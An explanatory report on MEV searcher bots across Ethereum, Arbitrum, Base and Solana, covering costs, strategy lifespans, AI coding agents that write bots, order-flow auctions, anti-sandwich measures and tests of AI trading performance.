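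Searchers also spend a lot of time reducing gas use, since a bot that needs less gas can offer the builder more. Luo and colleagues explain one method, which is to remove padding. Ethereum normally pads each instruction in a transaction to 32 bytes, and charges 4 gas for a zero byte and 16 for any other. An address takes up 20 bytes, so removing its 12 bytes of padding saves 48 gas, or about a seventh of a cent at 12 gwei and $2,500 per ETH.

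MEV Senpai described searchers who generated millions of keys to find an address with many zeros. Others wrote contracts in low-level code to save the gas used by the safety checks that an ordinary programming language adds, but those checks also prevent some of the mistakes that attackers exploit.

Somebody also has to watch the bot. The representative of jaredfromsubway.eth told Crypticwoods that the team had added safety checks a few days before the $25 million attack on sandwich bots in April 2023. He still didn't know whether the checks had saved the bot or the attackers had spared it.

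Dean Eigenman, co-founder of the investment firm Dialectic, told Blockworks that he spends much of his day searching through data and optimizing code. *Extending Sandboxes to New MEV Types*, a post on the Flashbots forum, reports that searchers strongly prefer remote access to a complete Linux computer over a simpler system that accepts only short pieces of code. They want to install their own software and run several programs at once.

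### Team size and running costs

The available figures come mostly from searchers themselves, and people whose bots failed are less likely to give interviews or talks. According to notes on the talk *How a below average programmer found his way into searching*, Libevm, a well-known searcher, recommended teams of two or three so that each member gets a reasonable share of the profit. MEV Senpai estimated in 2021 that about ten teams took 80–90% of the money from arbitrage, liquidations and sandwiches sent through Flashbots.

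A bot also needs a connection to the blockchain. Free public connections limit requests so strictly that a bot probably can't run on them, according to the programming blog hotpath.rs. Its owner has to rent a private connection or run a node. Competitive strategies can require much more expensive equipment, such as servers next to an exchange or a sequencer.

It's hard to say how long a beginner needs to make a profit. MEV Senpai was one of the top searchers when interviewed, about a year after starting to experiment, but that is unusual. hotpath.rs describes trying one of the simplest strategies, which is to collect tokens that other people have accidentally left in a liquidity pool. This needs no capital beyond gas fees but attracts heavy competition. According to hotpath.rs, it still regularly turns up amounts from a few cents to more than $10 on smaller chains.

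### How long does a strategy last?

Many searchers are active for only a few months. *A Study of MEV Extraction Techniques on a First-Come-First-Served Blockchain* (2023) followed 12 leading arbitrageurs on the Algorand blockchain from February 2022 to June 2023. Most traded only during certain periods, and the study names just three that stayed active throughout. Some of the others may have continued under new addresses.

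Even a bot that keeps running may need frequent changes. *How a MEV bot hunts without a mempool*, another post on the Flashbots forum, examines an arbitrage bot on Arbitrum whose operator released eight contracts in two months. In one burst, the bot sent 1,984 transactions in 167 seconds. Eight of those transactions made money, and the burst earned $2.53 after gas.

Profits fade partly because rivals copy one another. Flashbots used to publish the bundles that reached the blockchain, and MEV Senpai avoided sending his most unusual trades through it because rivals studied the list. Some owners deliberately make their code hard to read, as Luo and colleagues found in 334 of the 2,052 bots they studied. The operator of the Arbitrum bot also disguises its instructions, although decoding them uses extra gas on every attempt. Network upgrades reduce profits too, and they hurt the widest-scanning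 bots that Wu and Öz studied on Base.

A type of trade can stay profitable after most of the people who make it have quit. In 2021, MEV Senpai doubted that atomic arbitrage would remain a sustainable business for searchers like him. Yet searchers still kept about $34 million from arbitrage in the year to August 2025, according to Adadurov and colleagues' data. Libevm advised searchers to look for rare opportunities, which attract fewer rivals. But a bot that depends on them may go a long time without a trade, so its owner has to find several such strategies to earn a steady income.

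### Does a wallet make a program autonomous?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on both fields, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A system has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of strictly following rules written in advance. It has execution autonomy if nobody can tamper with it, censor it or shut it down.

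A wallet lets an AI agent pay and trade without asking a person each time. It doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and the agent's operators can still switch off the servers it runs on. Allen and colleagues add that software can also pay and trade automatically through ordinary financial companies, so it doesn't need a blockchain.

An MEV bot stops trading if its owner turns off the computer that sends its transactions. The owner can't switch off Ethereum, and a contract there may remain available for as long as the network exists, but a contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction.

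Other researchers use "autonomous" more loosely. Ye and colleagues describe AI agents as independent economic participants that act without human oversight. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a financial agent autonomous if it uses a language model, holds assets, and plans and makes its own transactions without needing approval for each one. Humans may still set the agent's goals and limits. This definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules, which include most MEV bots.

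One could object that the label matters little if the bot keeps making money. It can earn while its owner sleeps, and the owner's ability to turn it off makes no difference to a trader whose order it has just sandwiched. The owner also has little reason to turn off a profitable bot.

This is a good objection to the emphasis on shutdown, but people also keep a bot updated. Without updates, rivals would copy its trades, new exchanges would open that it couldn't use, and an upgrade might eventually break it. How long it would keep earning depends on the strategy, and the frequent changes to the Arbitrum bot suggest that some strategies would not last long. A program that could also maintain itself would depend on people much less, even if they could still shut it down.

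### Bots written by coding agents

The most detailed test of this comes from Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EVAGE*, who had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write MEV bots. One agent coordinates three others:

1. The first writes code that collects blockchain data and picks out possible trades.
2. The second writes code that plans each trade.
3. The third runs the whole bot on a copy of the blockchain at some past moment, and reports what went wrong.

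The coordinator sends each error back to the agent whose code caused it, and they repeat this until the bot makes a profit on at least one past opportunity. Wen and colleagues made the finished bot an ordinary program because a language model would take too long to choose the trades.

The agents first read research papers and reproduced six known strategies, and human experts checked that code. The agents later adapted 11 strategies to two more complicated types of pool on Ethereum, and moved six strategies to BNB Chain and two to Base. Wen and colleagues report that model fees were less than $60. The slowest move to BNB Chain took 2.4 hours, and some later ones were faster because the agents reused their earlier code. For comparison, the paper cites research showing that human searchers adapted to the rollup zkSync within a month of its release to developers.

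However, the searchers on zkSync had to make real trades, while the agents' bots only replayed old ones, with unlimited capital, no rivals and no payments to builders. Wen and colleagues therefore call the revenues upper bounds. They showed that agents can cheaply write working code for a new exchange, which is a large part of maintaining a bot, but they did not show that the code would earn money.

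The evidence that the agents invented strategies is weaker. Wen and colleagues credit them with five new ones, but each uses a known sequence of trades with a wider search for the best trade size. The code given to the agents already included the search method. Professional searchers routinely optimize trade size, as the MEV-X bot on Polygon does for every promising route.

The paper's main example also seems to contain a pricing error. A user sold about 369 ETH for USDC in a Uniswap pool. The agents' new bot then spent 1,904,211 USDC to buy 733.36 ETH there, at an average of about 2,597 USDC each. The reported profit is 71.32 ETH, compared with 9.80 ETH for the older strategy, which made a smaller purchase.

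Wen and colleagues calculated both profits with a daily exchange rate of about 2,876 USDC per ETH, but their data imply that the pool's price just before the user's sale was only about 2,596 USDC. At that price, the new bot would have lost about 0.3 ETH and the older one would have made about 0.9 ETH. The reported profits could be right only if ETH was trading about 10% higher elsewhere at that moment, which is very unlikely for such a heavily traded pair.

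Some of the agents' other mistakes would be easy to miss. One new strategy earned 496 ETH in simple pools, while the strategy it was meant to improve earned 761, because the new one stopped searching for the best size too early. In a separate test on BNB Chain, a single agent did the whole job without the three specialists, and its bots made 3.81 BNB, the chain's own currency, compared with 31.17 for the team's. The team's sandwich bot recognized six of the functions that traders use to place orders. The single agent's recognized only three and silently ignored the other orders, so an owner would have seen a bot that ran normally and found few trades.

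In *Honest Post-Mortem* (2026), a developer who goes by guidebee describes building trading bots. The first, an arbitrage bot on Solana, made a couple of dollars on a good day in 2024. Guidebee then built a much larger system, mostly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked four other AI models to review the design.

The new system worked in part but wasn't profitable enough to continue. It took about 2.3 seconds to get from a price quote to a completed trade, while the price gaps it was looking for now closed in milliseconds. It also had serious bugs:

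- It misread the balances of one type of pool and reported a profit of about 3% that didn't exist.
- It used a price of $91.72 for SOL when the real price was over $160. The outdated price carried a date in 1970.
- It loaded only 187 of the 1,336 pools on its list.

The developer blames slow equipment more than the code. Even a rival bot that seemed to have faster equipment was making only about $30 a month, by the developer's estimate. Qwen, one of the AI reviewers, had advised checking whether the strategy was still viable before doing more work on it. The developer later agreed the check should have come sooner, and moved on to strategies that don't depend on speed. AI had written most of the code and given sensible business advice, but the developer decided what to build and when to give up.

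Successful searchers may use coding agents much more than published accounts suggest, since they have little reason to share their methods. The operator who released eight contracts in two months on Arbitrum might have used a coding agent, but nothing on the blockchain would show it.

### Bots for sale

Companies also sell ready-made bots to people who can't write their own. The seller of one such bot, FRB Agent, tells customers that almost nobody makes a profit in the first week and that testing on Base or Arbitrum will cost $20 to $60 in gas. It also promises "big compounding gains" to those with more than $50,000 to trade. Because the seller profits from sales, its claims are poor evidence of either the difficulty or the gains.

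A searcher with a very profitable bot would usually lose money by selling copies, because the buyers would bid against the seller for the same trades. Luo and colleagues mention providers who supply the code in return for a share of whatever the bot earns, which gives them a better reason to offer a bot that works.

Other offers are scams. In a common one, a video or website advertises an "AI MEV bot" and explains how to deploy its contract and send it ETH. The contract has no trading strategy and passes the ETH to the scammer. An honest seller could show buyers a profitable bot's address and sign a message with its key to prove ownership, though past profits wouldn't guarantee that the strategy still works.

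## Are private transactions and order-flow auctions shrinking the profits?

Private transactions have helped shrink the profits from sandwich attacks on Ethereum, but the evidence doesn't show that they have reduced MEV as a whole. Arbitrage bots don't need to read anyone's pending order. Most of the other defences mainly change who receives the money that searchers pay for their place in a block.

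### How much trading is private?

A user can choose a private route in her wallet's settings, or the wallet's maker can choose it for her. The wallet then sends her signed order to a service such as Flashbots Protect instead of an ordinary Ethereum node. The service passes the order to builders, and everyone else should first see it in the finished block. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output* points out that she still has to trust those builders to keep her order secret and not trade ahead of it.

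*When Frontrunning is Alchemy* reports that private transactions made up 85% of trades and 95% of trading volume on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges in April 2026, but gives no source. Rosenmayr and Samadi found a similar share of volume, 92%, in the months before August 2026. They don't give a share of trades, so their work doesn't corroborate the 85% figure.

Lower figures for the private share usually count all transactions, including simple payments that no bot would attack. By that measure, the share rose from about 4.5% in 2022 to around 30% in 2024, according to CoinDesk (2024). *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports 31.8% in November 2024 and 50.1% three months later.

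All these figures include the bots' own trades. Researchers usually call a transaction private if it is in a block but missing from records of the public mempool, as *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) does. A searcher's bundle fits that definition. Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute about 49% of Uniswap's volume to arbitrage and sandwich bots. If that share holds for other exchanges and all the bots' trades are private, then about 84% of everyone else's volume is private (43 of the remaining 51 percentage points). Sandwich bots that watch the public mempool would then be competing for the other 16%.

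A private order can also be delayed. Pahari and Canidio (2025), in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, studied winning and losing blocks over eight minutes in December 2024. Some orders reached only one builder, which lost the auction for two or three blocks in a row. The orders then appeared in the public mempool, so their senders faced the risk of an attack as well as the delay.

### How an order-flow auction pays the user

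Private submission hides the user's order from sandwich bots, but it doesn't give her any of the profit from a backrun. An order-flow auction sells the right to backrun her and gives her part of the price. If she wants to spend 20,000 USDC in pool A from the earlier examples, the auction works like this:

1. She sends her order to the auction service, which shows searchers some or all of its details.
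2. Searchers calculate that a backrun would earn about 142 USDC, and submit their trades with bids. The service rejects any trade that would run before hers.
3. The service sends her order and the best bid to builders, who place the backrun directly after her purchase.
4. The winning searcher pays its bid, and part of the money goes to her.

Suppose the winning searcher bids 108 USDC, or 76% of the gain, the average for backruns in Adadurov and colleagues' data. Flashbots' auction, MEV-Share, gives users 90% of the bid by default, according to EconoTimes, so the user gets back 97 USDC and 11 are left for the builder and proposer. The searcher keeps 34 USDC before gas, the same as if it had paid all 108 to a builder. The auction would reduce the searcher's profit only if it attracted more bidders or bidders willing to bid more.

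Many such services also refund part of the tips that users pay for quick inclusion, usually 90%. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that users of the wallet MetaMask generally don't receive these refunds. Users who trade through MetaMask now pay an average tip of $1.20, up from about $0.15 in early 2024. A 90% refund of that tip would be worth $1.08 per trade. MetaMask often suggests the tip, so it may have a reason to suggest too much if it receives the refunds. This explanation for the higher tips is unproven, because the services pay refunds later in lump sums that outsiders can't match to individual trades.

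### How private orders leak on Ethereum

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports 30,607 sandwich attacks on Ethereum between July 2023 and June 2026 against orders that had never entered the public mempool. Seven bots carried out all of them, and their similar code and shared deployment history suggest that they had one owner. No builder's blocks contained a suspiciously large share of the attacks, so a dishonest builder is an unlikely source. About 63% of the victims' orders had gone through at least one order-flow auction.

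The auctions differ in what they show searchers. MEV-Share lets users reveal only some details of a transaction, along with a scrambled version of its identifier. MEV Blocker removes the slippage limit and mixes real orders with decoys. If a wallet sends the same order to both, a searcher can scramble the identifiers from MEV Blocker the same way and look for a match on MEV-Share. A match shows that the order is real and lets the searcher combine what the two services reveal. Of the orders that Heimbach and colleagues could trace to an auction, 28.3% had gone through both.

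A third service, Blink, shows the full order to approved searchers and relies on them not to misuse it. Blink had handled 62.2% of the traced orders. The orders could have leaked elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that an approved searcher was the attacker.

Because the auctions reject sandwiches, the attacker had to send its two trades separately, with no guarantee that they would land on either side of the victim's. Typically, 58 transactions came between the bot's purchase and the victim's trade, and another 131 came before the bot's sale. After fees, the seven bots made $254,566 in three years, less than a tenth of what jaredfromsubway.eth made in its best-known week of 2023.

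Orders can also leak without anyone misusing an auction. Ethereum occasionally discards a block that arrives too late, after everyone has been able to read it. Heimbach and colleagues found that bots sandwiched 2,875 private orders in a later block after they were exposed this way. The median attack made one cent after fees if the order had also reappeared in the public mempool, but $37 if it had appeared only in the discarded block, because few bots were looking there.

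### Intents and batch auctions

A user can avoid choosing a pool altogether by signing an intent, such as "at least 9.87 ETH for my 20,000 USDC". Specialists called solvers then compete to fill it. On CoW Swap, the process has four steps:

1. The service collects the intents that arrive within a short period into a batch.
2. Each solver proposes a way to fill them, by trading in pools, using its own tokens or matching users with each other.
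3. The service picks the proposal that gives users the best result.
4. The winning solver settles the trades on the blockchain, where a contract checks that every user gets at least the minimum she signed for.

UniswapX, a rival service, can instead start with a price that favours the user and gradually lower what she receives until a solver accepts.

If another user wants to sell 10 ETH for 20,000 USDC, a solver on CoW Swap can match the two orders. Ignoring fees, the buyer gets 10 ETH instead of the 9.872 she would get from pool A. The pool's price doesn't move, so no searcher can profit from a backrun. But if the solver can't find a match and uses pool A, the trade still creates an arbitrage, and the solver is in a good position to take it or pass its value on to the user.

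A study by Yuki Yuminaga, Dex Chen and a researcher called sui414 found that CoW Swap and UniswapX generally gave users better results than ordinary liquidity pools, according to *The MEV Letter*, a weekly digest on the Flashbots forum. Rosenmayr and Samadi say that solvers keep tips low, partly because CoW Swap combines trades. Their employer, Greenfield, has invested in CoW Protocol, but their figures come from public blockchain data.

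### Auctions for liquidations

A lending protocol can sell the right to liquidate its own borrowers. Chainlink's Smart Value Recapture (SVR) lets protocols do this by sending each new price to searchers through a private auction. Searchers bid to place a liquidation directly after the price update, and money from the winning bid goes to the protocol and Chainlink, rather than all of it going to a builder.

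In the earlier Aave example, a bot earned a liquidation bonus on 50,000 USDC of debt, paid the builder 1,298 USDC and kept 611. In an auction, the bot could bid the same 1,298 USDC and still keep 611. The borrower would lose as much as before, but part of the bonus would go back to the lending protocol. The protocol has to keep the auction short, because delaying the price update leaves bad loans open while the collateral may still be losing value.

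### Arbitrum's experiment with paid priority

In April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, an auction that sold a 200-millisecond head start for one minute at a time. Mamageishvili (2026) explains in *Do Ahead-of-Time Auctions Work?* that bidders had to estimate in advance what a minute of priority would earn them. The auction brought in $2 million in its first three months, according to The Block's *Arbitrum transaction ordering system Timeboost generates $2 million in fees*.

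Few searchers could use a full minute of priority profitably. *Constitutional AIP* (Offchain Labs, 2026) proposes replacing Timeboost, and in the discussion of that proposal the advisory firm Entropy reported that three bidders had won about 97% of the auctions. Most arbitrage bots did not use the head start, and 87% of atomic arbitrage and about 98% of liquidations took place without it. One searcher wrote that competing with Wintermute was impossible because it had enough capital to make a huge number of trades in its minute.

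In February 2026, Wintermute and Selini, the other leading bidder, began buying access from a reseller called Kairos. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails* (Öz, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) found that Kairos then won 75–80% of the auctions, while Wintermute and Selini bid much less than before. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so Arbitrum's average income fell from 63% of the top bid to 15%. Searchers earned about as much as before from the trades, so the money Arbitrum lost stayed with them and their reseller.

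According to Entropy, Timeboost had earned $7.46 million in total by mid-2026 but was then earning only about $2 million a year. Arbitrum switched to a priority gas auction on 23 September 2026, according to its *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*. Under the rules in Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)*, the sequencer sorts waiting transactions by tip every 125 milliseconds, and bidders can't see one another's offers, unlike in Ethereum's auctions of 2019.

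Waiting transactions move up the queue without paying more. Suppose the last transaction included in each round offers a tip of 4 gwei. A waiting transaction with no tip gains 1 gwei of priority per round, so after four rounds, or half a second, it ties with a new one that offers 4 gwei, and the older transaction goes first.

Some forum users feared that the change would bring sandwich attacks to Arbitrum. Offchain Labs replied that the sequencer still hides pending orders. Evidence from Base, which also sorts by tip and hides pending orders, mostly supports this reply. Heimbach and colleagues found only 1,889 sandwiches there in three years. Some followed a software bug that exposed orders in August 2023. Others happened without a leak because the victims' trades were predictable. Three wallets sold a similar amount of wrapped ETH about every two minutes, each time for a different token,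 and a bot exploited the pattern by buying first.

The new auction will probably take more from searchers than Timeboost did. In March 2026, Timeboost collected 1.74% of the revenue from atomic arbitrage on Arbitrum, according to Entropy. The equivalent shares were 7.34% for tips on Base and 28.83% for Ethereum's block auction. If Arbitrum only reaches Base's level, searchers will still keep over 92% of the revenue before gas and failed attempts.

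### Solana's attempts to stop sandwiches

Jito used to run something close to a public mempool for Solana. Validators that used its software received their transactions through a relay, which held each one for up to 200 milliseconds while searchers could read it. In March 2024 Jito closed this service because it was harming users. Some validators then set up private mempools, according to Blockworks' *Solana should reintroduce a public mempool, researcher says*, and sandwich attacks continued.

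The next step was to penalize those validators. The Solana Foundation and large stake pools, which collect people's SOL and assign it to validators, withdrew their support from the suspected ones. A validator with less stake produces fewer blocks and earns less. Heimbach and colleagues counted the attacks after each step:

| Period starting | What changed | Sandwiches per day | Share in suspect validators' blocks | Share spread over several blocks |
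|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jito's mempool still open | 9,000 | 50% | 39% |
| March 2024 | Jito closes its mempool | 28,000 | 7% | 13% |
| June 2024 | Solana Foundation removes validators | 46,000 | 16% | 15% |
| February 2025 | Stake pool Marinade excludes validators | 26,000 | 9% | 79% |
| October 2025 | Jito's stake pool removes validators | 20,000 | 2% | 96% |

A validator is "suspect" here if its blocks contained over 1.5 times as many sandwich attacks as its share of blocks would predict. The penalties seem to have worked against these validators, but the bots adapted by spreading their trades over several blocks. Attacks have more than halved since the second half of 2024. The decline may be partly due to the penalties, but the memecoin boom that winter had also raised the earlier numbers.

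The more recent victims are mostly customers of a few trading apps. Axiom's users made up over 37% of victims from the second quarter of 2025 onwards, at least 13 times their share of trades. Nearly all the affected Axiom orders carried a Jito setting that forbids frontrunning, but the setting applies only within Jito's own bundles, and only 16.5% of the sandwiches around these orders paid a Jito tip. Heimbach and colleagues can't tell whether the apps leak orders or their customers trade more of the obscure tokens that bots tend to attack.

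Heimbach and colleagues count $383 million in sandwich gains on Solana over three years, of which the bots kept $345 million after fees. Ghostlogs' estimate of $370 million to $500 million covers less than half that time, so the two estimates differ considerably. Heimbach and colleagues count only bots that made at least 100 sandwiches and met several other conditions, which probably explains part of the gap.

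Ben Coverston, a Solana researcher, proposed bringing back a public mempool. He argued that private ones had left the profits to a few validators, who could use the money to buy more stake and produce more blocks. With a public mempool, more bots would compete for each victim and keep less of the profit. The new data on fees support his reasoning. Solana's bots paid out only 10% of their gains, while bots sandwiching trades in Ethereum's public mempool paid out nearly all of theirs. But users might suffer more attacks, and victims lose just as much when a bot pays away its profit.

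### Changes to Ethereum itself

An encrypted mempool would hide orders without requiring users to trust a private service. The user encrypts her order, and a group of key holders or a timed procedure reveals its contents only after a builder has committed to its place in the block. Bots couldn't read the order in time to sandwich it, but they could still trade against the new price afterwards. Such designs remain proposals for Ethereum, whose public mempool still showed pending orders to everyone in October 2026.

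In-protocol builder separation is further along, since the Glamsterdam upgrade that includes it has reached a test network. The separation will have little effect on searchers' profits, because builders will still read the bundles they receive and sell places in the block.

### Is there less money to take?

The best evidence that profits are shrinking is that sandwich revenue fell by about three quarters between late 2024 and late 2025. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that sandwich bots paid over 60% of all MEV bot tips on Ethereum in early 2024. That share then fell steadily, which they attribute to private routes and services such as CoW Swap.

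It rose again to between 35% and 51% in the spring of 2026, when a new rival began to challenge jaredfromsubway.eth. Jaredfromsubway.eth was soon paying about three times as much per dollar traded as it had four weeks earlier. The rise doesn't mean that sandwiches had become more profitable, and builders probably gained most from the contest.

Total tips on Ethereum have also fallen since early 2024, but Rosenmayr and Samadi mainly blame a quieter market with fewer people buying new tokens. Private routes can't explain a decline in trades that nobody would have sandwiched.

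CEX-DEX arbitrage remains the largest strategy, accounting for 70–85% of MEV bots' trading volume and often half of their tips. It depends mostly on how much prices move. Its share of Uniswap's volume was over 45% in early 2025, fell as low as 5% around the start of 2026 and has since recovered to about 38%. Atomic arbitrage bots have been paying more in tips since the start of 2025. The three strategies together account for 49% of Uniswap's volume, not far below their peak of 56% in early 2024.

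Arbitrage opportunities have therefore survived, but wallets, solvers, lenders and blockchains now take part of the proceeds. That can reduce searchers' profits even if total proceeds stay the same. How much it has reduced them is unclear, because outsiders can't trace many of the refunds and private payments.

### What can a newcomer do without permission?

Atomic arbitrage is still open to anyone who can write a bot. Rosenmayr and Samadi find that no searcher regularly dominates it on Ethereum, unlike in sandwiching or CEX-DEX arbitrage. Flash loans can supply the capital, and builders accept bundles from searchers they don't know.

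A newcomer can also bid for backruns on MEV-Share, whose feed is public. MEV Blocker has one feed for everyone and another for selected searchers, while Blink requires approval. Access to a feed doesn't guarantee much income. Heimbach and colleagues checked 31,259 orders that bots had sandwiched on Ethereum and found only 484 for which a direct backrun would clearly have made money after gas. Most of the rest involved tokens with no second active pool, so orders for better-known tokens may be more profitable to backrun.

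Arbitrum has become easier for searchers to enter since September 2026, because they can bid for a single trade by adding a tip instead of having to buy a minute of priority. Liquidation bots can compete the same way, or bid in the lender's auction if it holds one. A new solver has to meet each service's rules and compete with firms that hold large stocks of tokens.

In nearly all these markets, the highest bidder takes the trade and everyone else gets nothing. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) proposes sharing the reward among several good bids, according to how much each adds to the competition. A searcher could exploit this by submitting the same trade under five names and collecting five shares, so the design limits how many bids can share a reward and destroys part of the money if too many arrive.

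## Could a more capable AI beat the established bots?

A more capable AI could probably find trades established bots miss, and it might bid better for the trades everybody finds. Better reasoning wouldn't give it a faster connection or a private deal with a builder. The best published result for a learning program comes from a simulation of past auctions on Polygon. Most language models that have traded real money in public contests have lost some of it.

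### Where would better reasoning help?

Searchers can beat each other through speed, access, bidding, finding overlooked opportunities and inventing strategies.

Reasoning helps least with speed. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a bot 6,000 kilometres from a sequencer is at least 30 milliseconds behind one in the same building. On Polygon, an auction stays open for about 250 milliseconds, and Seoev and colleagues put a message's round trip at 50 to 150 milliseconds. An AI can write faster code or advise its owner to rent a closer server, but established searchers already have fast code and nearby servers.

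Reasoning also cannot replace an exchange account or a builder's trust. Three searchers with close ties to builders took about three quarters of the CEX-DEX money that Wu and colleagues traced.

Bidding is a better prospect, although the program that does it can be tiny, as the Polygon study below shows.

Reasoning probably helps most with finding overlooked opportunities. A searcher has to read a new exchange's code, work out how it sets prices, and have a bot ready before the first big trade arrives. (An AI might also find flaws that let it drain a contract, but that is a different source of income.) Sarenche and Liu compared groups of searchers behind 577,264 arbitrages on Ethereum in 2023. One group kept a much larger share of its revenue than the others, which is consistent with it choosing trades that were cheaper to win. But unusual trades can also be expensive to win. Seoev and colleagues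 found that fewer bots competed for complex routes on Polygon, but that those bots bid a larger share of the value.

A new strategy could be worth more than any of these, but there is little evidence that AI can invent one. The "new" strategies that Wen and colleagues reported were refinements of known ones. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine leading models write stock-picking programs using data on Chinese shares from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest. None of the programs beat holding every stock in equal amounts in a simulation on 2024 data, which the models couldn't use for testing.

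### A learned bidder on Polygon

Seoev and colleagues tested whether a program that varied its bids could earn more than professional bots on Polygon, which bid a fixed share of the expected profit. They collected 223,356 transactions from December 2024 to September 2025 that each created an arbitrage opportunity. Only 17 searchers bid in those nine months, and five to eight were typically active each week.

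The researchers dropped the least valuable tenth of the opportunities, trained the program on the earlier half of the rest and tested it on the later half. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. For each trade worth v, the program saw details of the route and chose a share b to bid:

- If b beat the highest rival bid, the program made a profit of (1 − b)v. Its reward in training was roughly 1 − b, the share it kept.
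- If it lost, it made nothing and received a small penalty in training.

One version was also given five of the ten previous auctions. Seoev and colleagues tested both versions, first as an extra bidder alongside the existing searchers, then in place of the most successful one. "Available profit" in the table is what a bidder would have made by always bidding just above its highest rival. Profits are in MATIC, Polygon's currency.

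| Test | Bidder | Auctions won | Profit (MATIC) | Share of available profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside existing searchers | Learned, without history | 39.9% | 99,341 | 44.9% |
| Beside existing searchers | Learned, with history | 35.2% | 107,881 | 48.8% |
| In place of the leader | The leader itself | 53.9% | 33,998 | 56.5% |
| In place of the leader | Learned, without history | 58.5% | 45,070 | 75.0% |
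| In place of the leader | Learned, with history | 44.7% | 48,660 | 80.9% |

The version with history won fewer auctions but made more money because it avoided overpaying. Suppose ten trades are worth $10 each. A bot that bids 90% of each trade's value and wins eight of them makes $8, while a bot that bids 70% and wins five makes $15.

Including recent history mattered more than making the program larger. A version with history and only 16,899 adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a language model has, earned more than a version with 16 times as many but no history. A working bidder would have to decide in under a millisecond, so a language model couldn't place the bids itself, but it could design and retrain the small program that does.

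All these results come from replaying past auctions, although the paper's abstract describes the program as "deployed alongside existing searchers". The rivals' bids were fixed, so they could not respond to the program. In a live market, searchers who lost a large part of their profit would probably bid more. One professional searcher in the data was already raising its bids, since the addresses it added later bid higher shares on average. The test also left out auctions for which a bid would have arrived too late.

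The 81% result also depends on an assumption about losing bids, which are not public on Polygon. When the leader won an auction, Seoev and colleagues assumed that the next-highest bid was just below the leader's. On that assumption, no replacement could have made more than the leader in those auctions, so the program's 43% higher profit must have come from auctions the leader lost. If rivals actually bid much less, more profit was available than the researchers counted, and the program's share of it could have been below 81%.

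The paper reports no results for a simple rule tuned on the same data, such as always bidding 60%, so it's unclear how much of the gain required learning. The sums are also small. At an assumed 25 cents per MATIC, 107,881 MATIC is about $27,000, before server and staff costs.

### AI agents that trade between blockchains

Ye and colleagues studied AI agents that buy ETH on one chain and sell it on another. They used both real price data and simulations, and the price data are less encouraging than the simulations.

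The data consist of 23,000 trades between ETH and USDC on Ethereum, Arbitrum and Base, from five days in February and March 2026. Ye and colleagues averaged the prices on each chain over ten-second intervals and compared the chains whenever both had a trade. Dividing the cost of a trade by the price gap gives the smallest trade that breaks even:

| | Ethereum and Arbitrum | Arbitrum and Base |
|---|---|---|
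| Observations | 112, within 28 minutes | 954, over five days |
| Median gap | 0.031% | 0.010% |
| Mean gap | 0.044% | 0.013% |
| Gap exceeded 10% of the time | 0.086% | 0.027% |
| Assumed gas and bridge cost | $5.25 | $0.70 |
| Break-even trade at the median gap | about $17,000 | about $7,000 |

Ye and colleagues estimate that a $50,000 trade between Ethereum and Arbitrum would be profitable in 80% of intervals, while trades under $5,000 rarely would be. These estimates exclude the pools' trading fees, which are larger than the typical price gap between Arbitrum and Base. Even the lowest fees raise the break-even trade between Ethereum and Arbitrum to about $48,000.

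Some of the measured price gaps may not be opportunities. The price a trader pays normally includes the pool's fee, so comparing purchases on one chain with sales on another can show a gap even when the pools have the same price. Ye and colleagues found an average gap of 0.049% even between two pools that were both on Ethereum.

One of their simulations gives far more optimistic results. It draws 50,000 price gaps with a median of 0.03%, and trades of just $1,000 on Base and Optimism would be profitable in 30–40% of cases. But the median gap they measured between two rollups was only a third of the simulated median. The largest gap between Arbitrum and Base in five days was 0.077%, which would bring in 77 cents on a $1,000 trade that costs 70 cents to make.

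In another simulation, an agent learned which of 12 routes between four chains were reliable. It made $2,627 on average in 180 simulated days, while an agent that chose routes at random lost $135. But it won only 57 of 100 runs against an agent that took the highest estimated profit. Ye and colleagues set the routes' success rates themselves and generally made cheap routes more reliable, so the agent learned a built-in pattern that real markets may not have.

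The last simulation tests whether an attacker can predict an agent's trades. The agent trades about every ten periods, in similar amounts and on the same route. The attacker studies its last 20 trades and can then sandwich the next one. When the agent was fully regular, the attacker predicted the time and route of its next trade every time. When the agent varied its timing, size and route moderately, the attacker was right 54% of the time, and with maximum variation, 8%. But a more random agent also misses more good trades, so Ye and colleagues suggest an intermediate amount of randomness.

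An arbitrage bot trades when a price gap appears, not on a schedule, so the simulation probably exaggerates how predictable such a bot would be. But predictable trading is still dangerous. On Base, a bot exploited three wallets that sold ETH about every two minutes, and the attacker who robbed the bot jaredfromsubway.eth relied on knowing what would make it trade.

### Language models with real money

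Public tests of language models mostly involve predicting prices. In the first season of Alpha Arena, one of the best-known tests, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had $12,231 when the season ended on 3 November 2025, and DeepSeek had $10,489. The other four had between $4,126 and $5,799. Together, the six models lost about 30% of the money.

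The next season gave eight models $10,000 for each of four two-week contests in US technology stocks. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the capital. Four of the six belonged to xAI's Grok 4.20, which ForkLog says made money in every contest and gained 12% on average. The other seven models had two profitable results in 28 attempts. The contests seem to have covered the same two weeks, so Grok's four profits could have come from one lucky view of technology stocks rather than skill.

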